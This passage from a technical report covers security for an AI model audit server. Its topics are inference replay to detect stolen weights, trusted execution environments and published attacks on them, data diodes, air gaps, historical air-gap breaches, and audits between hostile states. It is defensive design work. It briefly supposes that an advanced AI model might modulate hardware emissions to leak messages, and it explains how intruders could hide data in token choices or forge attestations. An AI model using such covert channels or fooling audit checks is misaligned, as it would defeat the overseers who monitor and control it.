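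Cankaya removed the GPU from the replay by writing a program for ordinary processors that imitates every rounding step of four types of NVIDIA GPU. He tested it on a full pass through Qwen3 4B. This replay doesn't depend on NVIDIA's driver or firmware, so a flaw planted in either could not corrupt both the original run and the replay. The program is far too slow to check thousands of replies from a large model, but it could settle a few disputed ones. The same idea may help where one party has to check a replay on chips it doesn't trust.

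A sensible compromise is to run two replays. The main audit server uses the same arithmetic as production, in a separately built program, and checks the full sample with a tight threshold. A second, smaller server uses different code on different hardware and checks a few dozen replies a day with a looser threshold. It is meant to catch tampering that has already reached the main server. In the tests on Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 100 tokens were enough to detect software that used the wrong seed. Subtler changes would take thousands of tokens to detect, and the second server could miss an intruder who stayed within its threshold.

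## Running the replay inside a trusted execution environment

Even on a separate machine, the audit server's own administrators can read the weights and change the verdicts. A trusted execution environment (TEE) prevents most of this because the processor blocks access to the TEE's memory, even for the hypervisor and root users. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine this way, while Intel's older SGX protects a single program. AWS offers a TEE called Nitro Enclaves. Intel is phasing out SGX in favour of TDX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*, so a new audit server should not depend on SGX.

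### From start-up to the first replay

The processor encrypts whatever the TEE writes to memory and decrypts it only inside the chip. The host never has the key, so an administrator who copies the memory gets unreadable data. The hardware also disables debugging tools, which could otherwise show what the program is doing.

As the TEE starts, the hardware hashes each piece of software it loads, including the operating system and the replay program. Any change to the software changes these hashes, which are called measurements. The operator should put the alarm threshold and the sampling rule inside the measured image. If they are in a separate settings file, an administrator can lower the threshold without changing the measurements.

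Attestation lets another machine check the result. That machine sends a random number, and the processor returns a signed statement containing the number and the measurements. As IBM's *Beyond bits and bytes* explains, the other machine then validates the statement against the chip maker's certificates before it releases any secrets. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old statement.

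The main secret is the key to the weights, which stay encrypted on disk. *Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs, now Irregular, and Anthropic, 2025) describes how a TEE can obtain this key. The program in the TEE creates a temporary key pair and includes the public key in its attestation. A key service checks the attestation, encrypts the weights key with that public key and sends it back, so only the TEE can read it. An administrator can still start an altered replay program, but its measurements won't match the expected ones, so it won't receive the key and can't decrypt the weights. The secret key that expands the seeds can be sent the same way.

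Whoever controls the key service can get the weights, so the audit server's administrators shouldn't run it. In a cloud provider's standard key service, an administrator may need only a simple policy edit to gain access. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest keeping the key service offline except when a TEE needs it, which suits an audit server that loads its model once a day.

### Adding a GPU

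A GPU has its own memory, which the operator also has to protect. The simplest way is to buy a GPU with built-in support, such as NVIDIA's H100 or its successors. The GPU receives encrypted data, decrypts it in protected memory, switches off its debugging features and produces its own attestation.

NVIDIA's current design needs a TEE on the CPU as well as the GPU, although in principle the GPU alone could hold the key while the CPU passed along data it couldn't read. NVIDIA's Blackwell hardware encrypts the connection between the CPU and the GPU, as well as the links between GPUs. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the verifier checks attestations from both the CPU and the GPU, and the GPU releases its session keys only after those checks succeed.

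An operator can bridge a GPU without built-in TEE support to the CPU's TEE. Either the hardware allows only the TEE to use the GPU, or the operator treats the whole virtual machine as the TEE and assigns the GPU to it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that bridging isn't fully secure, because the data travels to the GPU unencrypted. Treating the whole virtual machine as the TEE also enlarges the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold.

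Large models need several GPUs, and attestation does not cover everything that connects them. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports that on NVIDIA's B300 servers, a customer can verify the GPUs but not the host software that controls the switches between them, or the routes programmed into those switches. The operator can reduce the risk by giving the audit server every GPU in the machine, so that no other job uses the same switches.

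### What changes for the audit server

The replay program can sign each file of verdicts with a key that never leaves the TEE. If the file also includes the measurements, the model's hash and the root of the log, anyone who trusts the chip can check which code audited which records. An administrator can't turn a mismatch into a match without invalidating the signature.

An outsider also needs to know what the measured code does. The company can publish the source code or show it to an auditor. The outsider can then rebuild it and compare the measurements, provided that every stage of the build, including the packaging of the final image, produces the same output each time.

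The host's administrators still control the power, the disks and the network. They can stop the replay, withhold records or delete verdicts, so the security team should investigate any missing file. They may also be able to restart the TEE from an old copy of its disk. Numbering the batches and keeping the latest number on another machine would expose this.

The audit server still needs the egress limit when the replay runs inside a TEE, because an attacker who takes over the replay program can reach the weights. The TEE would also hide the attacker from the security team's monitoring tools.

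### Speed on a GPU

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports that confidential mode reduced throughput by between 1.0 and 7.5 per cent on a B300 server running a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, depending on the length of the prompts and the number of simultaneous requests. These are the vendor's own figures, but the slowdown comes mainly from starting many small pieces of work and moving data between the CPU and GPU, and a replay should do relatively little of either. Even with a 7.5 per cent drop in throughput, the 42-minute daily run described earlier would take about 45 minutes.

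Confidential mode could also affect the honest noise. Some serving software times several versions of a calculation and picks the fastest, and NVIDIA had to change how one such program measures time in confidential mode. If the software picks a different version on the audit server, it may add numbers in a different order. The operator should choose the version in advance and measure the noise again with confidential mode on.

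### Speed on a CPU alone

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a system that runs safety tests on a model inside a TEE and publishes a signed result, so the developer and the auditor don't have to trust each other with the model or the test questions. They ran Llama-3.1-8B in an AWS Nitro Enclave without a GPU, compressing the weights to 4 bits to save memory. They compared the enclave with ordinary processors running the same compressed model and with a GPU running the model at 16 bits.

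| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Score on a knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 CPU cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 CPU cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 CPU cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| L40S GPU, no enclave | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave made the model only about 10 per cent slower, but it doubled the cost because the team had to rent a larger machine and leave half its cores to the host. The paper's summary gives the enclave's cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that is the ratio for an ordinary CPU. Based on the prices in the table, the enclave's ratio is about 48. Schnabl and colleagues expected that a GPU with confidential computing could reduce the overhead to about five times, and NVIDIA later measured a much lower overhead than that.

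A speed of 1.84 tokens a second can be enough for an audit server, which has no waiting customers and checks only a sample. It would be far too slow for a public service, where a customer would wait four and a half minutes for a 500-token reply and ChatGPT's 2024 volume would require more than 800,000 enclaves. Auditing 460 records a day of 1,000 tokens each would take three enclaves and cost about $27 a day. The larger sample of 12,460 records would take 79 enclaves and cost about $720 a day. Reading finished replies in a single pass should be faster than this, but a larger model would be slower. With a model of hundreds of billions of parameters, a CPU is probably practical only for a small sample.

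The audit server would also have to use the same weights as production, because a replay with 4-bit weights would look like a fault.

Leaving out the GPU removes its driver, firmware and attestation from the trusted computing base. However, a CPU rounds numbers differently from the production GPUs, so the operator would need a looser threshold or a program that imitates the GPU's rounding, such as Cankaya's. A CPU-only TEE therefore suits the small second server proposed in the previous section better than the main one.

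### Replaying only part of the model

Memory can be a tighter limit than speed. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a TEE with at most 16 GB of memory, too little to hold Llama-3.1-8B at 32-bit precision. Their system, AFTUNE, replays the model one block at a time.

Each layer of a language model takes the previous layer's activations as input. AFTUNE divides the layers into blocks. During inference, the production server saves the activations at the block boundaries and commits to their hashes before anyone chooses what to check. Later, the TEE loads one block, checks the saved activations against the hashes, recalculates the block and compares the result with the saved output. Each block's output is the next block's input, so checks of all the blocks together cover the whole computation.

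Recording the activations slowed inference on the two language models by 4 to 15 per cent, and checking one block took between 6 and 27 seconds. The checks don't need a GPU and can run in several TEEs at once. If an attacker has tampered with 100 of 1,000 blocks, a random sample of ten has about a 65 per cent chance of including at least one tampered block. Tampering confined to a single block is much harder to find.

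Precision is a more serious problem. At bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, rounding differences between honest runs were about as large as the differences caused by some deliberate changes that altered the model's prediction, so no threshold could reliably separate them. Jin and colleagues conclude that inference checks need at least 32-bit precision, which reduced the rounding errors 1,000- to 10,000-fold. Many production models run at 16 bits or fewer, and moving to 32 bits would make them considerably more expensive to serve.

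Storage is also a problem, because the saved activations took up about 0.8 to 3.8 megabytes per request for the language models. At ChatGPT's 2024 volume, even the smaller figure would add more than 200 terabytes a day to a log with 600 gigabytes of replies. AFTUNE checks the model's calculations but not the seeded draw that picks each token, so an intruder could still hide data in the choice of tokens. To detect weight theft, the audit server would have to add the token check from the first section.

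### Flaws and side channels

Attestation shows that the TEE loaded the approved code, but that code may contain bugs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that a flaw in the code that reads incoming data could give an attacker control of the TEE, so the audit server still needs its separate record reader.

An administrator could also start an old, previously approved image with a known flaw and exploit that flaw to obtain the weights. The key service must therefore stop accepting a version's measurements as soon as the company retires that version. It must also reject any TEE running in debug mode, since the host can see what such a TEE is doing.

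A malicious host can learn secrets without breaking the encryption. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) recovered users' prompts from virtual machines protected by Intel TDX by observing which parts of memory the software used as it turned words into tokens. Their attack, TDXRay, required control of the host's software but no physical access. Intel's threat model excludes this kind of side channel. An audit server that receives token numbers can skip that conversion, but other parts of the program might leak in similar ways. The weights may also be at risk. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights through patterns in encrypted data.

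Attestation also doesn't show where a machine is. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers could divert a connection from a genuine TEE to a compromised machine without the client noticing. They tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. For an audit server, a direct cable between the key service and the TEE would leave fewer places to divert the connection.

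### Physical attacks

Researchers published several cheap physical attacks in 2025 and 2026. Most use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between the processor and its memory. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) describes two of these attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, which used devices costing between $50 and $1,000.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extended the method to current server memory for less than $1,000. They extracted the key that an Intel processor uses to certify its attestations and could then forge attestations for software running outside any TEE. They also passed off an NVIDIA attestation from another computer as their own. SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue mitigations.

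*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that requires only one brief visit to the machine, $159 of parts and control of the host's software. The attack uses a device that makes the processor read outdated memory. On Intel TDX, the researchers could give a rogue virtual machine the measurements of an approved one. An altered replay program could then request the weights from the key service. The effect on AMD was more limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

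An attack called Fabricked gave attackers similar power over AMD machines without physical access. The Tom's Hardware article *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that the attack worked every time for an attacker who controlled the motherboard's firmware. AMD treated it as a vulnerability and issued firmware updates.

| Attack | Systems affected | Access needed | Vendors' position |
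|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap and Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Physical | Physical attacks excluded from threat models |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP; NVIDIA indirectly | Physical, plus control of the host | Intel and AMD: out of scope, no mitigations planned |
| Fabricked (2026) | AMD SEV-SNP | Control of the host, including its firmware | AMD: firmware updates |
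| DDRop (2026) | Intel SGX and TDX; AMD SEV-SNP to a lesser extent | One brief visit, plus control of the host | Intel and AMD: outside their threat models |

The attacker needs physical access to a machine, but it may not have to be the company's own. A thief could buy a similar server, extract its attestation key, use it to forge an attestation, and then request the audit server's weights key. Chuang and colleagues suggest releasing secrets only to listed processors in secure locations. This list is easy to maintain for an audit server because it has few processors.

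The list doesn't help if someone tampers with the audit server itself. A TEE defends well against an administrator who works remotely, but much less well against one who can also open the case, so the operator should make sure that nobody has both administrator rights on the host and access to the room. Technicians should work in pairs, and the company should inspect the memory slots when the server arrives and after every repair, since an attacker could fit an interposer during delivery.

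### The SL5 Standard and trust in chip makers

Commercial TEEs fall short of what the highest security levels require. For SL4 and SL5, RAND strongly recommends confidential computing that protects against physical attacks and in which the TEE itself generates and stores the key to the weights. Thiergart and colleagues note in the SL5 Standard that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. They also criticise NVIDIA's Blackwell because its memory isolation and code verification depend on the CPU's TEE. TEE.fail shows the risk of this dependence, since an attack on an Intel processor was enough to undermine the protection of an NVIDIA GPU.

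The standard calls for a GPU that can block the host's access to GPU memory, whatever the host's software does. Thiergart and colleagues point to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that removes the CPU from the trusted computing base. They also warn that an attacker might combine several approved GPU operations to leak data, which current products don't prevent. Companies have to raise such requirements with chip makers years in advance, because the features can't be added to finished hardware.

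Every attestation also depends on the company that made the chip. If someone steals the vendor's signing keys, or a government forces the vendor to use them, a false attestation will look genuine. Running the audit on TEEs from two vendors and comparing the verdicts would make forgery harder, but Schnabl and colleagues point out that a single broken TEE could then leak the secrets. Rival states may not accept a foreign vendor's attestations at all.

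### What large providers offer

Companies can already rent most of the necessary hardware. AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure all sell confidential computing, and Google announced a service with confidential H100 GPUs in May 2025. In a survey cited by VentureBeat, 18 per cent of organisations were using confidential computing in production and another 57 per cent were piloting it.

Some large AI providers also use TEEs for inference. Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp runs in TEEs, and Hornetz and colleagues name Apple, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI among the vendors that publicly rely on confidential computing for private inference. Even with these vendors, a chatbot reply may not come with an attestation the customer can check.

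These services mainly protect users' data from the host, whereas an audit server also has to prove how it reached its verdicts. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) found that commercial technology already existed for 15 of 20 proposed mechanisms for governing AI inference, but rated none adequate against a state-level operator determined to cheat. An operator can therefore buy the TEE, but will have to build the audit program, the key-release rules and the physical safeguards around it.

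## One-way links and full air gaps

A trusted execution environment shields the audit server's memory, but attackers can still reach the server over the network. A firewall restricts what they can send, but it is software, so an attacker who finds a flaw in it may be able to change its rules. Stricter arrangements use hardware to control when data can cross or in which direction, and an air gap removes the network connection.

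### From a firewall to an air gap

The smallest step up from a firewall is a link that opens only at set times. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and seven partner agencies, recommends this for connections that don't need to run continuously. The guidance is for computers that control physical equipment in places such as power stations and factories, but much of it also suits an audit server.

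If the audit server connects for one hour a night to collect records, outside attackers have only that hour to break in. But while the link is open, data can travel both ways. At 1 gigabit a second, an intruder already on the server could send out 450 gigabytes in the hour, and could send a 1 TB model compressed 16-fold in about eight minutes. The link therefore needs an egress limit. It should also be opened and closed by a physical timer that neither server controls.

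A data diode pointing inwards lets records in and nothing out, so the verdicts need another route, such as a printed sheet that a staff member collects. A second diode pointing outwards can send the verdicts automatically. With a full air gap, people carry all data in and out by hand.

| Arrangement | Records in | Verdicts out | Most that an intruder on the server could send out |
|---|---|---|---|
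| Firewall | Network | Network | Whatever the rules allow, or anything if the firewall fails |
| Link open one hour a day | Network | Network | 450 gigabytes a day at 1 gigabit a second |
| Diode inward | One-way fibre | Printed sheet | A few kilobytes per sheet |
| Diode each way | One-way fibre | Second one-way fibre | 10.8 TB a day at 1 gigabit a second; 3.2 megabytes a day at 300 bits a second |
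| Carried media only | Disk | Disk or printed sheet | As much as the outgoing media can hold |

An air gap is not automatically safer than a diode. A thumb-sized drive can hold 1 TB, so if a courier carries one out of the room every week, an intruder on the server could copy the whole model onto it.

### How a diode works

An ordinary fibre connection has two strands, one for each direction, with a light source at one end of each strand and a sensor at the other. A data diode leaves out the return strand, so no software at either end can send data back over the link.

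*Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (Story and den Besten, 2026) describes a data diode built from about $70 of parts. It uses two media converters, which turn electrical network signals into light and back, and a splitter. The splitter sends part of the light to the receiving converter and part back to the sender's sensor. Without this returned light, the automatic negotiation that starts a network connection fails and no data moves. Electrical tape covers the receiver's unused light source.

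Commercial data diodes can cost more than $100,000. According to *Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid* (2021), diodes were the only devices to have reached the highest grade of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products. They also seldom need patches, unlike firewalls, which need them regularly.

The software is the difficult part. Most network programs wait for the receiver to confirm what arrived and resend whatever is missing, but a diode can't carry the confirmation back. In tests by Story and den Besten, a basic program called netcat completed only 93.89 per cent of its transfers. Nearly all the lost data had reached the receiving computer, which didn't process it fast enough. Sending more slowly sometimes made matters worse. Two other free programs, UDPcast and lidi, were reliable once the researchers found the right settings,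 as was their own program, pydiode, which sends data redundantly.

On an audit server, lost data would look like tampering, because the server counts a missing record as a mismatch. The operator should therefore send each batch at least twice, and the server should check it against the signed root before the replay. A gigabit diode has enough capacity for this. At full speed, it could carry a day of ChatGPT's 2024 replies in 80 minutes and a 1 TB model in a little over two hours.

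The diode must also be the only connection. Story and den Besten joined their two test computers with an ordinary network cable as well, to automate the experiments. That is fine in a laboratory, but such a cable left in place after installation would make an audit server's diode useless.

### What an inward diode leaves open

Two classic security models explain what a data diode protects in each direction. Under the Bell-LaPadula model, a system keeps its secrets even after an attacker has taken it over, as long as no information can leave it. Under the Biba model, less trustworthy systems can't corrupt a system that receives no information from them.

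An inward diode carries data only into the audit server, so the weights can't leave through it, but a hostile record can still get in.

NCSC warns that a diode guarantees only the direction in which data travels. If untrusted data will reach software on the protected side, NCSC expects hardware to check the data's structure first. Audit records have a fixed format, so a small circuit could do this check. NCSC also describes using diodes to bring logs into an isolated monitoring system, which closely resembles an audit server.

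NCSC suggests that a site under attack could keep the links that hardware restricts to one direction and cut its other connections. A company that suspected an intrusion could then keep auditing while it disconnected almost everything else.

### Why two diodes make a loop

Suppose an attacker sends a record that takes over the replay program. The attacker's code searches the server and sends what it finds through the outward diode. The attacker reads that data and puts the next command in another record. Each fibre carries data in only one direction, but together they work like an ordinary two-way connection.

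NCSC calls this two-diode arrangement an "anti-pattern" when software on the trusted side processes untrusted data and manages the exchange, as a replay program would. An audit server with two diodes is therefore not air-gapped, and the operator should treat it as a networked server.

The arrangement can still be acceptable if the outward line is very slow. If the line carries one 12.5-kilobyte file of verdicts a day, stealing the weights would take thousands of years. That protection comes from the egress limit, while the second diode only stops commands from entering through the verdict line. An attacker could still use the loop to steer an intrusion or steal a key.

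### One audit cycle on carried media

A weekly audit of a service as large as ChatGPT was in 2024 would start with at least 4.2 TB of records. The logging device closes the batch, signs the root and writes everything to an encrypted drive. The encryption protects customers' conversations if the courier loses the drive.

The drive goes first to a scanning machine, which has no model weights and no network connection. The standard by Thiergart and colleagues requires this kind of staging area to be physically separate from internal systems. The machine checks the format of each record and copies the valid ones to a second drive that the audit team itself bought. For a rejected record, it copies only the hash, so the audit server can still check the batch against the signed root.

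The second drive is needed because a USB drive contains a small computer, and a tampered one can act as a keyboard and type commands. Copying the records to it keeps unknown devices away from the audit server. The scanning machine is still exposed to them, so the team should rebuild it from a clean image after each use. Under the standard, staff also record which scanner version checked each batch so that they can rescan old data when the scanner improves.

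Two people then take the second drive into the audit room. The server checks the signature and the root, draws its sample and starts the replay. Reading 4.2 TB at 500 MB a second takes about two hours and 20 minutes, and replaying 12,460 records takes another 42 minutes at the speed assumed earlier.

The verdicts can leave the server on paper, printed as a QR code. At one bit each, 12,460 verdicts take up 1,558 bytes, and a single QR code holds up to 2,953. The remaining space is enough for the server's signature and the random number it used to draw the sample. The security team can use that number to work out which record each bit refers to. An intruder who filled the code every week would need about 400,000 years to send out a 1 TB model compressed 16-fold, but a stolen key would fit on one sheet.

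The drive that was plugged into the audit server could contain the weights, so it must never leave the room intact. The team should shred it there rather than erase it, because ordinary overwriting can miss the spare memory in solid-state drives. The first drive was plugged into only the scanning machine, so the team can wipe and reuse it.

Shredding a large drive every week is wasteful, and an operator can avoid it by sending the courier twice. On the first trip, the courier brings in only the signed root, and the server prints the random number that determines the sample. On the second, the courier brings only the sampled records, which come to tens of megabytes and fit on a write-once CD. An intruder outside now knows the sample but can no longer change the records without breaking their match with the root.

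### Bringing in a new model

The weekly audit soon becomes routine. Most of the work comes when a new model arrives, because the delivery includes new software and nobody in the audit room can download anything that is missing.

The audit team first builds the replay software from reviewed source code and packages it with every library, driver and test file it needs. Thiergart and colleagues ban interactive coding environments on machines with direct access to the most sensitive weights, so an engineer who finds a bug while in the room has to leave, change the source, then test, sign and carry in a new version. Adding a forgotten library this way can easily take a day.

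The team can prevent many of these trips by first installing the package on a similar machine outside the room. That machine has its network cable unplugged and uses an openly available model instead of the company's own, so the test reveals missing files without creating another copy of the secret weights.

The weights then arrive on an encrypted drive, which stays in the room. Two people, each holding only part of the decryption key, load it, and the server compares the hash of the weights with the entry in the model ledger. The standard requires two people to approve operations on the weights together, and one of them must be a custodian with the highest internal clearance.

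The team also has to measure the honest noise again. If the alarm threshold is part of the signed software image, as recommended earlier, changing it means signing another image and carrying it to the audit server. The team can avoid this second delivery by measuring the noise on the trusted machine that tests the model before release, if that machine's hardware and software match the audit server's. The old model should stay on the audit server until the team has checked the last records it produced.

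A practitioner's blog, tianpan.co (2026), describes similar work for companies that run language models on isolated networks. The test program has to include its benchmark data, and the dashboard and the tool people use to label correct answers both have to run inside the isolated network. The labeling tool is usually the slowest part to set up. An audit server doesn't need one because its program compares tokens instead of relying on human judgements.

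Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) has run a leading model on an isolated network. The laboratory moved its Venado supercomputer to a classified network in 2025 and announced on 28 August that the machine was running OpenAI's o3. OpenAI had released o3 to the public in April and had launched its successor, GPT-5, three weeks before the announcement. Installation may explain only part of the delay. For an audit server, though, even a short delay would leave records that it can't replay.

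### The price of delay

Finding a mismatch is of little use once the theft is complete. Rinberg and colleagues classify thefts by speed. A fast theft ends before people can react, for example because 10,000 servers each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights. An intermediate theft takes days or weeks, and a slow one takes months or years, by which time the model may have lost its value. Hand-carried media matter most for fast and intermediate thefts.

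If the weights have size *W*, the service sends out *R* of data a day, and a share *f* of that data is stolen weights, the theft takes

*T* = *W* / (*fR*) days

With *W* at 1 TB and *R* at 1 TB a day, *T* is 1/*f* days, so a thief who uses a seventh of the traffic finishes in seven days. If a courier collects the records once a week, a theft that starts just after a collection and uses more than a seventh of the traffic will finish before anyone checks the records. Scanning, replay and investigation add to the delay, so the real threshold is below a seventh.

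The table gives the share of traffic an attacker would need to finish before the verdict.

| Delay before the verdict | Full weights (1 TB) | Weights compressed 16-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Impossible | Impossible |
| 1 day | 100% | 6.3% |
| 1 week | 14% | 0.9% |
| 30 days | 3.3% | 0.2% |

These shares count only the stolen data. If the replies also have to read naturally, the attacker can use at most about 9 per cent of the traffic, as calculated earlier. Stealing the full weights then takes 11 days, so a weekly courier arrives before the theft is complete, but stealing the compressed weights still takes less than a day.

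One remedy is to lower *R* by limiting egress from the inference service. For a weekly courier to be safe even if all the outgoing data were stolen, the company would have to keep *R* below about 143 gigabytes a day for the full weights, or 8.9 gigabytes a day for the compressed ones. A large service could compress its replies from 1 terabyte a day to about 90 gigabytes, which is below the limit for the full weights but not for the compressed ones. A small internal service that sent out 5 gigabytes a day would be below both limits.

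An inward diode shortens the delay. Records can arrive every hour, and the server can replay 460 of them in about a minute and a half. The verdict is available little more than an hour after the earliest reply in the batch, if someone is on duty to collect the printed sheet or a slow outward line carries the verdict. In an hour, an attacker could send at most 42 gigabytes. The security team can also check the monitor from Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues every hour, rather than once a week as it would with a courier.

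A company can also use both, with a main audit server behind a diode that checks records every hour and a small air-gapped server that rechecks a few of them each week. The small server could be the one proposed earlier, which runs different code on different hardware. Its weekly checks would be too slow to stop a fast theft, but they could reveal that an intruder had taken over the main server.

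The weekly delay matters very little against a slow theft. If replay forces a thief to spread the theft over 400 days, a week is less than 2 per cent of that time.

### Two designs from 2026

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes purpose-built sites for running trained models at SL5. The design divides each site into strictly separate partitions and places data diodes between zones with different levels of trust. It uses formal methods, mathematical proofs that a system meets its specification, to verify the protocols that carry data between the zones. The software is fixed, connections are limited and few people can enter. RAND recommends such sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and concludes that companies could build them now with proven technology.

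*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a March presentation by Comer and Young (2026), sets out similar choices for a data centre that must withstand a state attacker. They started from the losses the site has to prevent and removed every process and feature it could do without. The resulting design tolerates delay, works intermittently and has no networking. They argue that adding controls to general-purpose systems has limited potential.

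Most commercial AI services could not operate under these restrictions, but an audit server can operate under nearly all of them because it does one job and has no customers waiting. The exception is the requirement that the software stay fixed, since each new model may need changes to the replay program.

The SL5 Standard by Thiergart and colleagues covers a much larger system, in which a company also trains models and does research. The system's network has no outside connections but can span several sites, joined by encrypted links. Traffic on each link passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one product doesn't expose it. "Air-gapped" here describes the whole network, and thousands of machines inside it may still be connected to one another.

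That network contains Weight Enclaves, which are smaller isolated networks for systems with direct access to the most sensitive models. Each enclave occupies a single site and has no network connection to any other enclave. The standard's rules on signed code and capped output, described earlier, apply to each enclave, and any output above the cap must travel on encrypted media. The enclave rooms have no windows or wireless devices. At least two authorised people must be present whenever anyone is inside, and people without the highest clearance need an escort.

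An audit server would belong in an enclave because it holds the weights. The inference servers it checks might not belong in one, since the standard allows no publicly accessible systems on the network. A company that serves the public would have to bring its records into the enclave through the staging area. The first version of the standard also leaves some important details open, including the size of the outbound cap and whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building.

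The two designs differ on timing. RAND thinks construction can start with existing technology, while Thiergart and colleagues aim to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029 and point to security features that today's AI chips lack. They differ partly because RAND's sites only run finished models. Nevo wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025) that no existing facility could both make full use of leading AI systems and defend them against the most capable states. He recommended starting with small pilots that run models but don't train them. An audit server would make a good pilot because its failure wouldn't interrupt the AI service it checks.

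### How air gaps have failed

According to Nevo, attackers can reach air-gapped networks through methods that include planted portable devices, compromised suppliers, bribed staff and leaked emissions. Cases of each general kind are well documented.

In 2008, malware spread from an infected flash drive in a US military laptop to classified networks. It crossed the barrier between the networks because people carried the drive across. William Lynn, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, disclosed the incident in 2010 and blamed a foreign intelligence agency.

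Stuxnet, which researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant. It could spread on USB drives, and investigators traced its early infections to Iranian companies, including industrial suppliers. An early version recorded normal sensor readings and played them back to the plant's operators during an attack, which closely resembles an audit server giving false approval. The attackers didn't need a connection out of the plant because their program already contained its instructions. An air gap can therefore prevent the weights from leaking even when the server's verdicts are worthless, so the scanning machine and the signed software matter as much as the lack of a network connection.

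Suppliers and couriers can be a danger even when the equipment has no network port. In 1984, the US National Security Agency found Soviet bugs in 16 IBM typewriters from American diplomatic buildings in the Soviet Union. The bugs, some of which had been in place for years, detected which keys a typist pressed and sent the text by radio. An audit team should buy its equipment through a channel that attackers can't easily predict, inspect it on arrival and then keep it under guard.

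In 2010, Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst, gave WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of documents from classified networks that had no internet connection. Manning had permission to use those networks and copied files onto ordinary discs. Requiring two people to be present and removing every disc writer and unused USB port from the audit room would each make such copying harder.

Emissions are harder to notice because the attacker may never enter the building. In 1985, the Dutch engineer Wim van Eck used a modified television set to reconstruct the picture on a computer screen from its radio emissions. The SL5 Standard requires shielded rooms and, for machines that process the most sensitive models, shielded racks that weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion in power. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an advanced AI model might vary its hardware's emissions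 to send messages.

Such a channel would be most useful for small secrets. At 1,000 bits a second, a 1 TB model compressed 16-fold would take almost 16 years to leak, but the 256-bit key that expands the seeds would take about a quarter of a second.

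## Audits between parties that do not trust each other

The sections above assume that the company audits itself, so isolation only has to keep intruders out. When a regulator or a rival state wants the result, each side must also guard against the other. The company could rig the replay to hide forbidden work, and the auditor's equipment could copy the company's model weights or its users' conversations.

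*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes an audit for the hardest case, an agreement between hostile states about how each may use AI. The agreement might, for example, allow only approved models and ban their use for covert influence campaigns. Cankaya calls the two sides the prover and the verifier, but this report calls them the owner and the auditor, because one owns the data centre and the other audits it. Cankaya assumes that each side may be a government working with all of its companies. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, published the design as a working draft in June, and nobody has yet built the whole system.

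### One request, from prompt to verdict

A customer's prompt reaches a group of a few hundred AI chips over a fibre link, and the reply leaves over the same link. A network tap copies everything that passes over the link, including staff logins, file transfers and other customers' messages. It splits this stream into groups of packets, without sorting the traffic first, and hashes each group. Its circuits do little else and nobody can reprogram them, so an attacker has very little to exploit.

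The tap sends only the hashes out of the building. Both sides store them, and the owner recalculates each one from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap sent nothing more. The tap adds no timestamps, because their last digits could hide data. Instead, each side records when the hashes arrive. The owner keeps the plaintext and writes a manifest listing what each run of hashes contains.

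Later, the auditor challenges a random selection of the hashes. The owner sends the matching data, the manifest entries and the settings needed for a replay into an air-gapped environment on its own site. This environment contains at least three small clusters of computers, one trusted by the owner, one by the auditor and one by a third party. The clusters use different hardware, software and suppliers. Each cluster checks the data against the hashes, reassembles the prompt and reply from the packets, and replays the model. It then checks whether the agreement allows that model and that use. Deciding whether a use is allowed can require judgement, so Cankaya suggests that AI "inspector agents" could read the conversations.

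The clusters compare their verdicts, and nothing leaves unless they agree. If they find no problem, the outgoing message can be just the challenged hashes. If they find a violation, it can give the hashes of the suspicious data without revealing the data.

An owner who can't produce data that matches a hash fails the challenge outright. If the replay gives a different reply, or the clusters produce different results, the two sides investigate. Investigating differences between the clusters is essential because the owner could otherwise block every verdict against it by making its own cluster return a different result.

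### Glass instead of shared chips

The two states could try to design one audit computer that both trust, but Cankaya advises against it. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon. This leaves the layout intact and is nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. One commenter replied that tests of the chip's random numbers would expose this attack, but accepted the general point. Arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. A TEE has the same weakness because it also relies on a chip that both sides would have to trust.

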